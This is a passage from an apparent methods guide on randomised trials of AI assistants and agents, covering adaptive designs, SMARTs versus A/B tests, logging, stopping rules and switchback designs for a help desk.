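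The data for testing the designs came from a trial in which 1,298 people had 2,400 interactions, each with one of four AI medical assistants and about one of ten medical scenarios. The outcome was whether the person chose the right course of action. The trial had given each assistant 600 interactions. In repeated samples from these data, the best adaptive designs reduced the mean squared error by about 5% to 8%, so they could match the accuracy of equal randomisation with roughly 120 to 190 fewer interactions. A team without the systems to change probabilities safely would therefore lose little by randomising equally. The trial randomised only which assistant a person used, so it can't show which sequence of actions an assistant should take.

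### SMARTs and A/B tests for outreach messages

Many companies already run A/B tests, which are two-arm randomised trials. *Simulating A/B testing versus SMART designs for LLM-driven patient engagement* (Basu, Schillinger and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a SMART for reminding simulated patients about overdue preventive care.

In the SMART, a language model first sent either an empathetic or a factual text message. Patients who didn't respond were randomised to different message timings, and those who still didn't respond were randomised to contact from either the model or a person. The alternative was three A/B tests, one for each choice, each with a third of the patients. The aim was to detect whether a choice worked better for some patients than for others.

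| Difference to detect | Stage | Power of the SMART | Power of the A/B tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of message tone varies with age | First | 6.7% | 25.1% |
| Effect of timing varies with race or ethnicity | Second | 14.7% | 25.7% |
| Effect of human contact varies with chronic disease | Third | 97.2% | 28.6% |

These are the results for the largest sample and the largest differences between patients. The SMART was far better at the last stage and worse at the other two. According to the paper's text, the SMART also did better on race and ethnicity, but the figures show the opposite. Both designs too often found differences that didn't exist. For race and ethnicity, this happened about a quarter of the time, partly because the team didn't correct for testing many differences at once.

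The SMART also seemed much cheaper, at $17.90 per additional patient engaged, compared with $128.10 for the A/B tests. But its patients could receive up to three contacts, while patients in the A/B tests received one, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of following up from the value of the trial design. A patient-outreach company also pays two of the paper's authors. The simulation is a reason to consider a SMART when the important choice comes late, but it doesn't show that SMARTs are generally better than A/B tests.

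### Randomising a live agent

Neither the outreach simulation nor the medical-assistant trial is a SMART of a working AI agent, but the design is easy to transfer. At the help desk, the software could randomise each new ticket between answering at once and asking a question. If the first answer failed, it could randomise again between a second answer and escalation. Suspected fraud would always go to a human, and the agent would handle every other turn as usual.

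A trial works best when it randomises only a few turns, where the developer doesn't know which action is better. With ten 50:50 choices, only about one ticket in a thousand would follow a given policy throughout. The developer can also give a riskier action a probability of 10% instead of 50%, but the tickets that receive it then need larger weights.

A separate program should make the random choice and record the available options, their probabilities and the result, along with the other data a useful log needs. If the agent doesn't comply, for example by asking a question after being told to answer, the ticket should stay in the "answer" group for the main comparison. Moving it would make the groups differ in whatever led the agent to deviate, such as unclear messages. If customers often return, the developer should randomise customers instead of tickets, so that nobody experiences both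 policies.

The model, prompts and tools should stay the same during the trial. If an update can't wait, both groups should get it at the same time, and the analyst should compare the groups within each version.

**Stopping rules.** A developer who checks the results every day and stops at the first significant difference will often be stopping on a chance result. Checking five times at equal intervals, each time at the 5% level, raises the risk of a false positive to about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five checks brings the overall risk back to 5%. Stopping for harm can require weaker evidence than stopping for success, because ending the trial of a promising policy too early usually does less damage than continuing a dangerous one. Both rules need to be in the protocol before the trial starts.

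**Cases that affect one another.** Randomising individual tickets can give the wrong answer if the tickets compete for the same staff. Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 tickets a day and its specialists can handle 100 of them. Specialist help raises a ticket's chance of success by 50 percentage points, and escalated tickets that the specialists can't reach go back to ordinary staff. The old policy escalates 10% of tickets and the new one escalates 20%. The specialists would handle 100 tickets a day if either policy were used for every ticket, so switching would gain nothing.

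In an A/B test with 500 tickets in each group, the new policy escalates 100 and the old one 50. These 150 tickets share 100 specialist places, so about 67 go to the new policy's tickets and 33 to the old policy's. The new policy appears to solve $(67-33)/500\times50\approx3.3$ percentage points more tickets, but only because it takes specialists away from the other group.

A switchback design avoids this by applying one policy to the whole help desk for a period, then switching to the other. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these designs as alternating between policies on a schedule fixed in advance. Here, the company could randomise which policy it uses each day, and the comparison between days would correctly show no gain.

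Switchbacks have their own problem, carryover. If unreached tickets waited overnight instead of going back to ordinary staff, a day under the new policy would leave a backlog for the old one. The company could use longer periods and exclude the first few hours of each from the analysis. Wen and colleagues propose a design that accounts for how today's assignments affect later conditions and limits the damage if its model is wrong.

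Randomising by day reduces the effective sample size. Sixty days at this help desk produce 60,000 tickets but only 60 randomised units, and the standard error has to account for variation between days.
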